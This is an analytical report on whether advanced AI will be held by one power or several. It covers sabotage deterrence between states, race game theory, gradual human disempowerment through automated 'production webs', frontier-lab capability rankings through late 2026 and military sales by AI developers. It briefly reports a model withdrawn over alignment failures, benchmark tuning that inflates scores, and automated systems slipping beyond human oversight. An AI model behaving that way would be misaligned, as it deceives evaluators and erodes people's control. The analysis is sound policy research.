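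Sutskever and Brockman wanted to judge the structure by what it would allow, regardless of what Musk said he intended. Their own plans were incomplete by that standard. In July 2017, Brockman had sketched a path from a non-profit to a company that also made hardware, and finally to a "government project", with two question marks in place of a date. Handing AGI to a government would have taken it away from Musk and Altman, but it might have given a president the same unilateral control.

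### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs the risk of a single holder of advanced AI against the supposed benefits of merging the labs in the United States and allied countries.

The most obvious reason to merge Western labs into a single project is to reduce racing between them, although teams inside the project might still compete. The gain depends on how bad the racing would otherwise be, and governments could restrain separate labs by regulation. Competition can also improve safety when labs look for faults in one another's systems, publish safety research to seem responsible, or sell to customers who can tell which product is safer.

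Merging AI projects into one could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. Pooling Western chips might lengthen it and leave more time for a pause at the critical stage. But China might pool its own chips, or blockade Taiwan to interrupt the chip supply. A single project might also be slow and bureaucratic, which would shrink the lead, though people who think AI is advancing too fast might welcome the slower pace. And a government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it politically harder to stop at the critical stage.

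A single project would have fewer systems to protect from theft, but if it grew larger than the separate labs combined, it would have more employees to bribe and more buildings to break into. Attacks might also come earlier, before its defences were ready. Forethought concludes that a merger is more likely to stop less capable thieves from stealing models than to stop China, which has the skill and would have an even stronger motive.

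The strongest argument against the merger is that it would concentrate power. If the merged project had no competitors, fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and the project would have less reason to sell good AI cheaply to the public. It would also work more closely with the American government, making two centres of power less separate. Its charter could require it to sell access and publish its risk assessments, but it could break those promises more easily than a firm could give up customers it needs to survive.

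Forethought's best guess is that centralisation is "probably net bad", though it is very uncertain. It is more confident that no one should be very sure centralising would be good. It also thinks that how well the project or projects are run matters more than how many there are.

The judgement rests partly on the essay's estimate that the chance of disaster from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) is below 10 per cent, which is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who puts it at 50 per cent could accept every step of the argument about concentrated power and still prefer one project if they thought a merger would greatly reduce that risk, which the essay treats as doubtful.

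Forethought also disputes the claim that a merger will happen anyway. Training costs may rise until only a few firms can afford them, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, two firms can split the revenue and both make a profit. One firm's runaway lead could still centralise power without a merger. To prevent this, Forethought suggests that governments make the leader sell its competitors the parameters of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. This would limit the leader's advantage without eliminating it.

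### Why rivals might attack a single project

The Forethought comparison mostly concerns how one project would affect its own society. Other countries might act before they know how the project would affect them.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. The paper describes how China would likely respond to a hypothetical American project that gathers chips and top researchers in a desert compound to build superintelligence. Satellites could easily find the compound. China would be in danger if the project lost control of its AI and at the project's mercy if it kept control, so China would have reason to stop the project before it finished.

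They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy. A rival would begin with espionage. It might then bribe an employee to corrupt the training data, or hack the computers so that the finished model performed badly for no obvious reason. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks on the cooling systems or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and as a last resort threaten targets unconnected with AI.

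Hendrycks and colleagues think a defender could do little about this. No one can yet protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build, could raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. They conclude that the standoff already exists and that governments should keep it stable. They want each side to make clear what it would attack and why, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary chatbot service. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also suggests that mutual sabotage may be the default, and notes that the threat alone might lead countries to police themselves.

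*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, gives a similar warning, starting from two assumptions behind the case for an American race: that superintelligence would overwhelm every other military, and that governments know this. But governments that know this have a strong motive to attack the leader early. America could race without much risk of war only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, could not see its progress, or believed they might win. Rivals who did not understand the stakes would not be racing, so America would not need to race either. Hiding the electricity use, supply chains and staff of so large a project would be very hard. Rivals who believed they might win would be close behind, which would leave the leader no spare time for safety.

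Better security would keep spies from stealing the research and erasing the lead, but it would also make bombing the project more attractive to rivals. Katzke and Futerman add that an AI able to defeat any army abroad would also give the few people in charge of it a decisive advantage at home, so an American victory might end the liberal democracy it was supposed to defend.

They then argue that a race is a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if it believes the other will. Their illustrative numbers give a country these payoffs:

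| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Country races | 2 | 1 |

If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average, while racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above 1/9, about 11 per cent. This threshold is sensitive to the value of winning alone. If that value were 9 instead of 2, a country would need to be more than 50 per cent sure that its rival would hold back. If it were above 10, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma.

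Another example in *The Manhattan Trap* shows why good intentions are not enough. Suppose American officials think there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they don't. If they regard Chinese dominance and loss of control as equally bad, they will race. If inspections lowered the chance of China building one to 5 per cent, they would not. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

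Critics of sabotage as a deterrent doubt that it would work like nuclear deterrence. In a 2025 commentary for the research organisation RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned whether MAIM would be as stable as its name suggests. A nuclear power can retaliate after an enemy has fired, but a country that relies on sabotage has to strike first, during peacetime, based on a guess about its rival's progress. It may start a war over a system far short of superintelligence, or act only after the superintelligence exists. David Abecassis, a researcher at MIRI, argued in the same year that such a threat needs a clear line that both sides can observe. The start of fully automated AI research is a poor candidate because it happens inside a company's computers.

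Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead. They also report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. If he is right, the country ahead in AI cannot disarm its rivals, and they have less reason to attack it. Rendall and colleagues answer that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make governments quick to strike in a crisis. They do not think that China is yet set on racing to superintelligence, which makes an openly declared American bid for supremacy look especially unwise, since it might push China into the race.

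### The danger of having nobody in charge

If no one gains sole control, several powers with advanced AI will have to coexist. Bostrom's early case for a singleton included the worry that competition favours whatever survives and multiplies, whether or not anyone would have chosen it. Chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* explores what that might mean for wages.

Human workers take about two decades to raise and train, but a company can copy an AI worker in minutes. If an AI worker could do any job and cost a dollar an hour to run, companies would profit by making more copies until the growing supply of workers pushed the wage down to a dollar. A person who needs ten dollars an hour to live could then no longer earn a living. Bostrom compared such people to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and about 2 million by the early 1950s, after tractors and cars had taken over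 their work.

Unlike horses, people can own things. Bostrom thought that anyone with even modest investments could become rich as the economy grew, and that a small tax could support everyone else. But this protection could fail over time. If the human population grew without limit, each person's share of the income would eventually fall to subsistence level again. AI owners who spent their profits on luxuries or charity would also lose ground to those who spent everything on expansion. If the AI workers had feelings, there might be trillions of them living at the edge of survival. If they had none, the result might be what Bostrom called "a Disneyland without children", an immensely productive civilisation with nobody in it to benefit.

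A central authority could limit copying and enforce the tax. Several governments could do the same by agreement, but each would be tempted to let its own companies copy freely and take business from companies in the other countries.

Andrew Critch, who had criticised plans to stop other projects by force, described how such competition could end in extinction even if nobody intended it. In his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, companies adopt software that recommends better management decisions. Firms that adopt its advice sooner grow faster, so boards replace more and more managers, and then engineers, with software. The automated companies begin trading mainly with one another, forming what Critch called a "production web". Their dealings become too fast and complicated for any regulator to follow. The web gradually uses up resources that people need but machines don't, such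 as farmland, drinking water and breathable air.

Every company in this story is doing roughly what its owners built it to do. If one withdrew, the others would take its business and the process would continue. Critch therefore argued that making each AI obey its owner would not be enough, and that researchers should study the whole process, regardless of which companies or machines carry it out.

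Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues broadened the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They observed that economies, governments and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they depended on people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. A government funded by oil revenue can neglect its citizens, and one funded by taxes on automated companies might do the same. People could still vote, but the companies would have money for lobbying, AI would write much of what voters read, and strikes would cause no disruption. Losing influence in one area would make it harder for people to keep it in the others.

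Kulveit and his co-authors suggest measuring how much influence people still have and limiting what AI may do in politics and the economy, but they admit that no one has a convincing plan to stop that influence from declining. Hendrycks and colleagues, who favour a world of several powers, also warn that society may lose control by handing decisions to automated systems until it can no longer do without them.

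An obvious objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* is that people with obedient AI could ask it where competition was leading and tell it to stop. The owners of five competing companies might each learn from their AI that the race was ruining them, and its advice might also help them find a workable treaty. The paper's argument is least persuasive if AI makes agreements much easier to design and check, and strongest if competition moves faster than negotiation or if the people losing influence have nothing left to bargain with.

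### What each side would have to show, and positions in between

The accounts of AI-enabled coups and gradual disempowerment both assume that institutions will stop needing people. In a coup, a small group deliberately exploits this, while gradual disempowerment happens through millions of separate decisions to buy the cheaper service. A reader who doubts that AI can replace most soldiers, officials and workers should give both accounts less weight.

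Anyone who regards a single controller as the main danger has to show that several powers could keep one another in check without going to war or destroying everyone's livelihood through competition. Having rivals is not enough, since they may all neglect their own citizens. Examples of competing governments agreeing to limit a profitable technology and enforcing the limit would help the case. Those who fear competition more have to explain what would keep a central authority answerable once it no longer needed anyone's help. A constitution is a weak safeguard if the authority's own AI enforces it. They would also need a way to establish the authority without provoking the attacks that Hendrycks and Katzke expect.

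A coup could take days and be irreversible, while disempowerment over decades would leave time to notice and respond. That is a reason to guard against a coup first, unless the remedies for it make the slow decline harder to stop, as spreading AI among many owners may do.

Several proposals would centralise only part of the work. Forethought suggests a joint project that would train and test the underlying models, but would have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Alternatively, separate labs could continue but would need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable system. Nobody would then own the whole industry, though anyone seeking control of it would have a reason to take over the body that grants approval.

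An international project would spread control among governments. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), published as work in progress, examines how desirable such a project would be and what its best feasible version might look like. One note in the series includes a draft treaty in plain English. The note's author tentatively considers the project feasible and desirable but warns that the specifics are almost certainly off.

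Bostrom's open global investment model would instead spread ownership of the companies that build AGI. A pension fund in Brazil or a state investment fund in Norway would profit if an American lab succeeded. Foreign governments whose citizens owned part of the lab would have less reason to sabotage it or start a competitor. The lab's managers would have to answer to shareholders as well as regulators. The model relies on company law, which courts and investors already understand, so it could start sooner than a new international organisation.

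The shares would mostly go to people who already have money, and people without savings would depend on a government to buy shares or tax the profits. A foreign shareholder's claim would depend on the company's home country honouring it, which is why Bostrom stresses protection against expropriation. China might not accept shares in an American company as a substitute for its own AI, and the US government might not let it buy many. Wide ownership would not guarantee shared control. Musk's 2017 plan for OpenAI allowed other investors, but it gave him an initial majority on the board and a veto over new members.

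## Is one lab pulling ahead? The evidence to 2026

Kokotajlo expects one lab to leave the others behind once AI does most of the research, while Hanson and Christiano expect several labs to stay close. At the end of November 2026, several labs were close. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that the three big American labs all released new flagship models that month: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th.

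Fable 5.2 led narrowly. The blogger thezvi reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that it scored 173.4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure published by the research organisation Epoch AI, and that Gemini 4 Carbon came second with 169.8. At the pace of the last two years, that gap is about three months of progress.

### How the index works

A single benchmark stops being informative once every leading model scores close to 100 per cent. Epoch AI therefore combines 41 benchmarks, using the models that took several of them to work out which are harder. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which resembles the one that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. In simplified form, the model's expected score on a benchmark is

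1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get 50 per cent. If α is 0.2, a model 5 points above the difficulty should get 73 per cent, and one 30 points above should get 99.8 per cent. At that height the benchmark can no longer separate good models from better ones, so the harder benchmarks decide the ranking.

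Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Points have no meaning outside the index, but they can be converted into time. Epoch AI found that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1, so a gap of 14 points equals about a year of progress.

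Epoch AI acknowledges several weaknesses in its scores. All the scores shift slightly whenever new results arrive. Developers may publish only flattering results. Epoch AI tries to offset this by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. Developers can also tune a model to the benchmarks, which makes it look more capable than it is.

A single number also hides differences between tasks. In Anthropic's own comparison, Gemini 4 Carbon beat Fable 5.2 by 53.9 to 51.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of automating office work. On a set of legal tasks, OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 8.6 per cent and Fable 5.2 scored 7.2 per cent.

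### How often the lead changes

OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for about a year after its release in March 2023. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead then changed hands 17 times. The first change came with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, and the latest in Epoch AI's data came with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The median model led for about seven weeks. After GPT-4, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at just over three months.

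The 17 changes are changes of model, not necessarily of company. In the scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026, the lead passed from one company to another nine times, and one OpenAI model replaced another the other eight times. OpenAI had the top model about 80 per cent of the time between the release of Claude 3 Opus and that of Fable 5, so first place was a good deal more stable than it appears from the count of 17.

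OpenAI held first place for long periods but never built a runaway lead. Its o1 model scored 142.7 on release in December 2024, 7.5 points ahead of the best rival, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 135.2. That gap was about twice Anthropic's lead over Google in November 2026. DeepSeek came within 3 points in five weeks, and Google took first place after fifteen weeks.

The table below compares the best model each leading developer had released by 1 September 2026. The last column converts the gap in points into months at a rate of 14 points a year.

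| Developer | Best model | Score | 90% range | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 | 4.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 155.2–159.6 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 154.6–158.3 | 5.2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 154.5–158.3 | 5.4 |
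| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 155.2 | 153.5–157.2 | 6.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 153.4–157.8 | 6.3 |

The ranges for Anthropic and OpenAI overlap almost completely, so the index did not show which of them was ahead. Google looked nearly five months behind, but its entry came from Flash, its line of smaller and cheaper models. Ten weeks later, Gemini 4 Carbon put Google in second place. The table ranks the models each company had released, which may be much less capable than what it could build.

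A second index, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), shows a similar pattern. In June 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored nearly 5 points higher than any other lab's best model. In September, GPT-6 Astra matched Fable 5.1 at about 40 per cent of the cost per task, ending Anthropic's clear lead after about three months. Fable 5.2 then took first place alone, and GPT-6.2 Astra came second on its release.

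### Followers outside the big three

Open-weight models are also fairly close. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 they have trailed the best closed models by about four months, or 8 index points, although 8 points usually corresponds to nearly seven months. The two measures can differ because the time lag depends on when an open model matches an older closed one, while the gap in points depends on which other models have come out since. Four months is probably too low if open-weight developers tune their models to benchmarks more than others do, and Epoch AI has seen some evidence that they do.

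Chinese developers release most of the strongest open-weight models. Epoch AI found that every model to lead its index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. Developers' own estimates can be lower. When DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, it estimated that the model was 3 to 6 months behind the leaders, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). On Epoch AI's central estimate, V4 scored slightly below GPT-5, which OpenAI had released more than 8 months earlier.

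An average over many benchmarks could miss a large lead in one dangerous skill. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release, measures hacking ability separately. In April 2026, AISI rated GPT-5.5 the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks. GPT-5.5 could also complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. It seemed about as good as, or slightly worse than, Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model at carrying out a whole attack.

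Two companies had therefore reached a similar level at nearly the same time in the skill that worried governments most. But AISI's tests cover only the models that companies agree to share, and a simulated network may be easier to attack than one with alert defenders.

### Few firms can afford the frontier

The number of developers near the front could still shrink, because training a leading model is becoming very expensive. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had multiplied by 2.4 each year since 2016, a rate that makes costs about 80 times higher after five years. They expected the largest runs to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

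Computing power shows the same trend. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 18 times as much computation to train GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as it did to train GPT-4 two years earlier. A developer competing at this scale needs a rich parent company or investors willing to supply enormous sums. SpaceX, which owns the lab xAI, raised $75 billion by selling shares to the public in June 2026, according to Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*.

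The economist Anton Korinek and the policy researcher Jai Vipra analysed what such costs might lead to in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). A developer pays for training once, however many customers it has, and then pays relatively little to serve each one. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $5 a year per customer to run. A firm with 10 million customers has to earn $105 a year from each to break even, while one with 500 million has to earn only $7. The larger firm can charge less and attract more customers.

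Korinek and Vipra also found economies of scope, because one general model can do many jobs that used to need separate products. They worried that the market might tip, so that an early advantage in customers, data or revenue would keep growing until rivals could not catch up. They were also concerned about vertical integration. A company such as Google, which designs chips, runs data centres, trains models and owns the products people use them in, could favour its own models at every stage.

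They nevertheless described competition at the time as fierce, and some evidence since then weakens the case for tipping. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek trained its R1 model with roughly a hundredth of the computation used for GPT-4.5. R1 came out five weeks before GPT-4.5 and scored 2 points higher. The comparison slightly favors DeepSeek because R1 was a reasoning model, which uses extra computation each time it answers, and GPT-4.5 was not. But it shows that a follower with the right method can compete using much less training computation than the leader.

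The market concentration that Korinek and Vipra worry about would not by itself produce a single project. American competition authorities measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the results. Under their 2023 guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Three firms with equal shares would score about 3,333, though none would be ahead of the others.

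The number of AI firms can change independently of the gap in capability between them. Rising costs could drive out every firm except Anthropic, Google and OpenAI while those three kept overtaking one another every few months. Customers might then pay too much, and a handful of executives would have far too much influence, but no lab could dictate to the other two. One lab could also build a system that no rival could match while dozens of other firms stayed in business. Figures on market share and training costs are therefore weak evidence about whether any lab has a decisive lead. The most direct evidence is about how fast research moves inside each lab.

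### Is AI-run research widening the gap?

A lab could pull far ahead if its AI made its research much faster than its rivals'. The companies have begun to publish figures on how much AI speeds up their research, but nearly all of these figures are self-reported.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February, though people still supervise the work. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of each task Claude had led, and outsiders cannot repeat the measurement.

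Anthropic has also reported that it found no sustained doubling in its rate of progress that it could attribute to AI. The two results are compatible. If Claude completed 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the research would take 74 per cent as long, so progress would be about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, Claude would have to complete half of the work instantly. The calculation leaves out experiments that nobody would have had time to run without Claude, which could make the gain larger, and the time people spend checking its results, which makes it smaller.

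OpenAI made a comparable claim in the same month, announcing in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and choose the priorities. More than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene, according to the news site Help Net Security.

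Jaeho Lee and Thomas Kwa of Epoch AI, which is outside the labs, examined the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and looked for days when a contributor completed an unusually large amount of difficult work. The share of working days that met this standard rose from about 2 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8 per cent a year later. That is a large change, but in only one software project. Writing more code also does not speed up research in proportion if researchers still have to wait for chips to run experiments.

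If AI were already speeding up one lab's research dramatically, the leader's scores on Epoch AI's index should have started to curve upwards. Up to June 2026 they rose in nearly a straight line. Epoch AI's trend line, extended to 9 November, predicts a score of about 168, with a 90 per cent range of roughly 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 scored 173.4, just inside the top of that range.

That could be an early sign of acceleration or ordinary scatter, and one model is not enough to tell which. But Gemini 4 Carbon was also above the line, so at least two companies had improved faster than expected. For one to break away, it would have to speed up while the other did not. The method may also be slow to detect an acceleration. Epoch AI explains that the paper tested it on a simple case in which progress speeds up suddenly, whereas a real acceleration might build gradually.

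Anthropic and OpenAI both report rapid gains from using AI in research, so these gains have not yet given either an obvious advantage over the other. They may matter more against companies that have no comparable system. Transformer reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's researchers were using its Fable model and a related, less restricted model, Mythos, to automate much of their work, while the company blocked outsiders from using Fable for frontier AI development. Anthropic at first hid this restriction from customers, then disclosed it after an outcry.

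Anthropic said it imposed the block because foreign adversaries might use Claude to erode America's lead. Whatever the motive, a lab that keeps its best research assistant to itself can use its current lead to get a faster start on its next model. Rivals can limit this advantage by building good research assistants of their own, as OpenAI is trying to do.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

Public rankings cover only models that outsiders can use. Epoch AI has no results of its own for systems that a company runs only internally, so a lab could be far ahead without the rankings showing it.

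This has already happened on a small scale. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not sell it to the public. Selected partners were already using it to find and repair flaws in software, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). OpenAI held first place on the index at the time, but Epoch AI's September scores do not include Mythos Preview. Anthropic may therefore have taken the lead about two months before Fable 5 gave it first place in June.

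Even a public release can leave a model's full ability uncertain. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. When Artificial Analysis tested the first version of Fable, the safeguards passed about 8 per cent of the tasks to an older, weaker model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that independent testers could not measure how much the safeguards had lowered the score, because Mythos 5 had no public release.

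OpenAI has held models back too. It judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework, and released it to selected customers first in September 2026. The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, never reached the public because OpenAI withdrew it over alignment failures, as thezvi reported in *AI #188*. For some weeks, OpenAI therefore had a newer model than any ranking showed.

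Governments can also delay a release. According to Hashim in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, the White House told OpenAI in June 2026 not to make GPT-5.6 public yet and approved its early customers one at a time. A rival that released a model in those weeks might have looked further ahead than it was.

These delays matter because they are as long as the gaps the rankings are meant to measure. Hassabis estimated that the public uses systems three to six months behind those in the labs. Suppose two labs have released equally good models, but one finished its model six months ago and the other three months ago. If both have kept improving at the same rate, the first lab is three months ahead. Anthropic's measured lead over Google in November 2026 was also about three months, so differences in release delays could have created all of it or hidden a lead twice as large.

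A lead of several years is harder to hide. Staff at the leading labs talk to one another and change employers, partners see unreleased models, and AISI tests some of them early. To hide its lead, a lab with an AI a generation ahead of its rivals' would also have to avoid using it in ways that people could notice. In June 2026, 21 large organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos, an increase that even people who had never heard of the model could have noticed.

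### What a breakaway would look like

Followers taking longer and longer to catch up would be a more worrying sign than a single large gap, which would not be enough on its own. OpenAI's o1 had a large gap and lost it within fifteen weeks. If Google and OpenAI each released two more flagship models and none of them matched Fable 5.2, Anthropic's lead would already have lasted longer than any since GPT-4's.

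To pull ahead, the leader would also have to improve faster than everyone else. If Anthropic started gaining 28 points a year while its rivals kept gaining 14, its lead would grow from 3.6 points to 17.6 within a year. The rivals would then need about fifteen months to reach the level Anthropic had reached by then. If all three labs gained 28 points a year, the world would change much faster, but no lab would pull away from the others.

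Public scores would probably reveal a lab's lead late, so measurements from inside the labs would be more useful. OpenAI began to provide these in November 2026, when it published its progress in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, and asked other companies to do the same, according to thezvi in *AI #196*. It measured progress by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better.

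If every lab reported its models' perplexity on the same text, outsiders might see a sudden improvement at one lab months before it sold the resulting model. The labs would have to agree on the text and keep it out of their training data. Perplexity also would not reflect gains from later stages of training, where developers teach models to reason and use tools. Independent evaluators working inside each lab could check for those gains by giving all the labs' unreleased models the same tasks.

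Another sign would be a lab giving up money it could easily earn. If a company stopped selling its newest models and moved most of its chips from customers to internal research, even as rivals took its business, it would presumably expect the research to be worth more than the lost sales. It might instead be acting out of caution, as OpenAI did when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. To tell the difference, an outsider would need to know what the company was doing with the model, particularly whether it had stopped using it or was using it to build the next one.

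## Military customers: what changes when a developer has rivals

Hassabis once hoped that a single careful project would build AGI. If that project had refused to work for an army, the army would have had to do without AGI. Several companies now sell models of similar ability, so a refusal by one of them mostly changes which company the army buys from.

### How much a refusal withholds

Count the capability an army wants as 1. If the developer refuses, a substitute appears with probability *q*, and it is worse than the original by a fraction *k*. On average the army still gets *q*(1 − *k*), so the refusal withholds

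1 − *q*(1 − *k*)

If the developer is the sole supplier, *q* is 0 and its refusal withholds the whole capability, which is 1. If a substitute is certain to appear and is 10 per cent worse, *q* is 1 and *k* is 0.1, so the refusal withholds only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. These numbers are illustrative, and the real *k* would vary with the task. A navy might lose a ship if its model were slightly worse at finding submarines, but the same shortfall in drafting supply orders would hardly matter.

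The value of *q* depends partly on what other developers decide. Suppose a developer has three rivals, and each independently has a 50 per cent chance of selling. The probability that at least one sells is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent, so with *k* at 0.1 a refusal withholds about 21 per cent of the capability on average. If all four refuse together, *q* falls to 0 and they withhold everything. A developer that sells because it is sure the others will also makes it more certain that the army gets the capability. Open-weight models limit what even a joint refusal can achieve, because an army can download them without permission and they trail the best closed models by only months.

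The formula leaves out several reasons for refusing. Some people think it wrong to help build a weapon even if someone else will build it anyway. A public refusal can strengthen a norm, which may change what other companies are willing to sell. Refusing can also keep employees who would otherwise resign. And a developer that is willing to refuse can bargain for limits on how the army uses its product. Rivals weaken this threat, because a buyer who can get 90 per cent of the capability elsewhere will not concede much for the rest. The formula also leaves out a reason for selling, which is that the substitute may come from a less careful company.

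A refusal to supply the military would have the greatest effect if it came from the only supplier, but the state would then also have the strongest motive to override it. Few governments would let one company decide whether their army could have a technology that an enemy might soon possess. The Defense Production Act of 1950 already lets an American president make companies accept defence contracts and fill them ahead of other orders. Christiano's warning that a dominant firm's assets might be confiscated also applies here. If DeepMind had stayed alone at the frontier, it could have kept its work from armies only as long as governments allowed it. A government with several suppliers can drop one that refuses, so it has less need to compel it.

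### DeepMind's condition and Google's first refusal

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis obtained a pledge that Google would never use DeepMind's AI for military or weapons purposes. The TIME interview *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025) describes the pledge as part of the contract. OpenAI did not yet exist, and DeepMind could reasonably expect to be alone or well ahead. The condition was also easy for Google to accept, because DeepMind had little to offer an army at the time and was best known for a program that had taught itself to play Atari games.

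The pledge covered only DeepMind, so the rest of Google could still work for armed forces. In 2017 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, started Project Maven to use AI to identify people and vehicles in drone footage. Google supplied some of the technology. In 2018 several thousand employees signed a protest letter, some resigned, and Google announced it would not renew the contract. The Free Press Journal's *Google Signs Deal With Pentagon* cites the episode as the reason Google withdrew from certain defence work.

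In June 2018 Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms. The company said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. That autumn it dropped out of bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. DeepMind, Hassabis and his co-founders went further that year by signing a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision.

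Google's refusals in 2018 deprived the Pentagon of very little. Palantir and other contractors continued working on Maven, and Microsoft won the cloud contract the following year, although the Pentagon later cancelled it. Google refused despite having many rivals for this kind of work, mainly because its employees objected. Having rivals therefore does not force a developer to sell to the military, but it does reduce the effect of refusing.

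### Hassabis's reasons for dropping the pledge

On 4 February 2025, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, announced new AI principles that no longer included the list of forbidden applications. By then, according to Perrigo, Google was selling its services, including DeepMind's AI, to the US military and other armed forces. TIME had reported a contract with Israel's defence ministry in 2024, so Google's military business predated the new principles.

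Perrigo asked Hassabis that spring whether he had compromised on military use to have the chance of building AGI. Hassabis said he didn't think so. He argued that the world had become much more dangerous and that no one could still assume democratic values would win, so Google needed to work with governments. He added that doing so also helped Google work with other regulated industries, such as banking and health care.

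His other reason was that comparable technology had become widely available. He said DeepSeek's models and Meta's Llama were "maybe not quite as good" as the best proprietary ones but still pretty good, and that once such a model is public, anyone in the world can use it for anything. In the formula's terms, he was saying that *q* was close to 1 and *k* was small.

Hassabis then distinguished this "commoditized" technology from work made for a particular customer. In that custom work, he said, DeepMind planned to concentrate on areas it was uniquely suited to, such as cyber defence and biosecurity, where he thought it had a moral duty to help because it was the best in the world. This reverses the argument from availability, which says that DeepMind may sell ordinary models because refusing would make little difference. Now it should sell its specialist work because refusing would make a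 large difference. Someone who accepts both arguments can never cite the size of the effect as a reason to refuse, so they have to judge the work by its purpose. Cyber defence is much easier to justify than choosing targets.

Hassabis also told Perrigo that nothing had changed about Google's principles, because a project's benefits still had to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. The 2018 principles included a test of that kind, which Google kept. But they also included the list of things Google would not do whatever the benefits, and Hassabis had helped to remove it. The test alone lets managers approve a weapons project if they judge it useful enough, which the list was meant to prevent.

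### Google's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon

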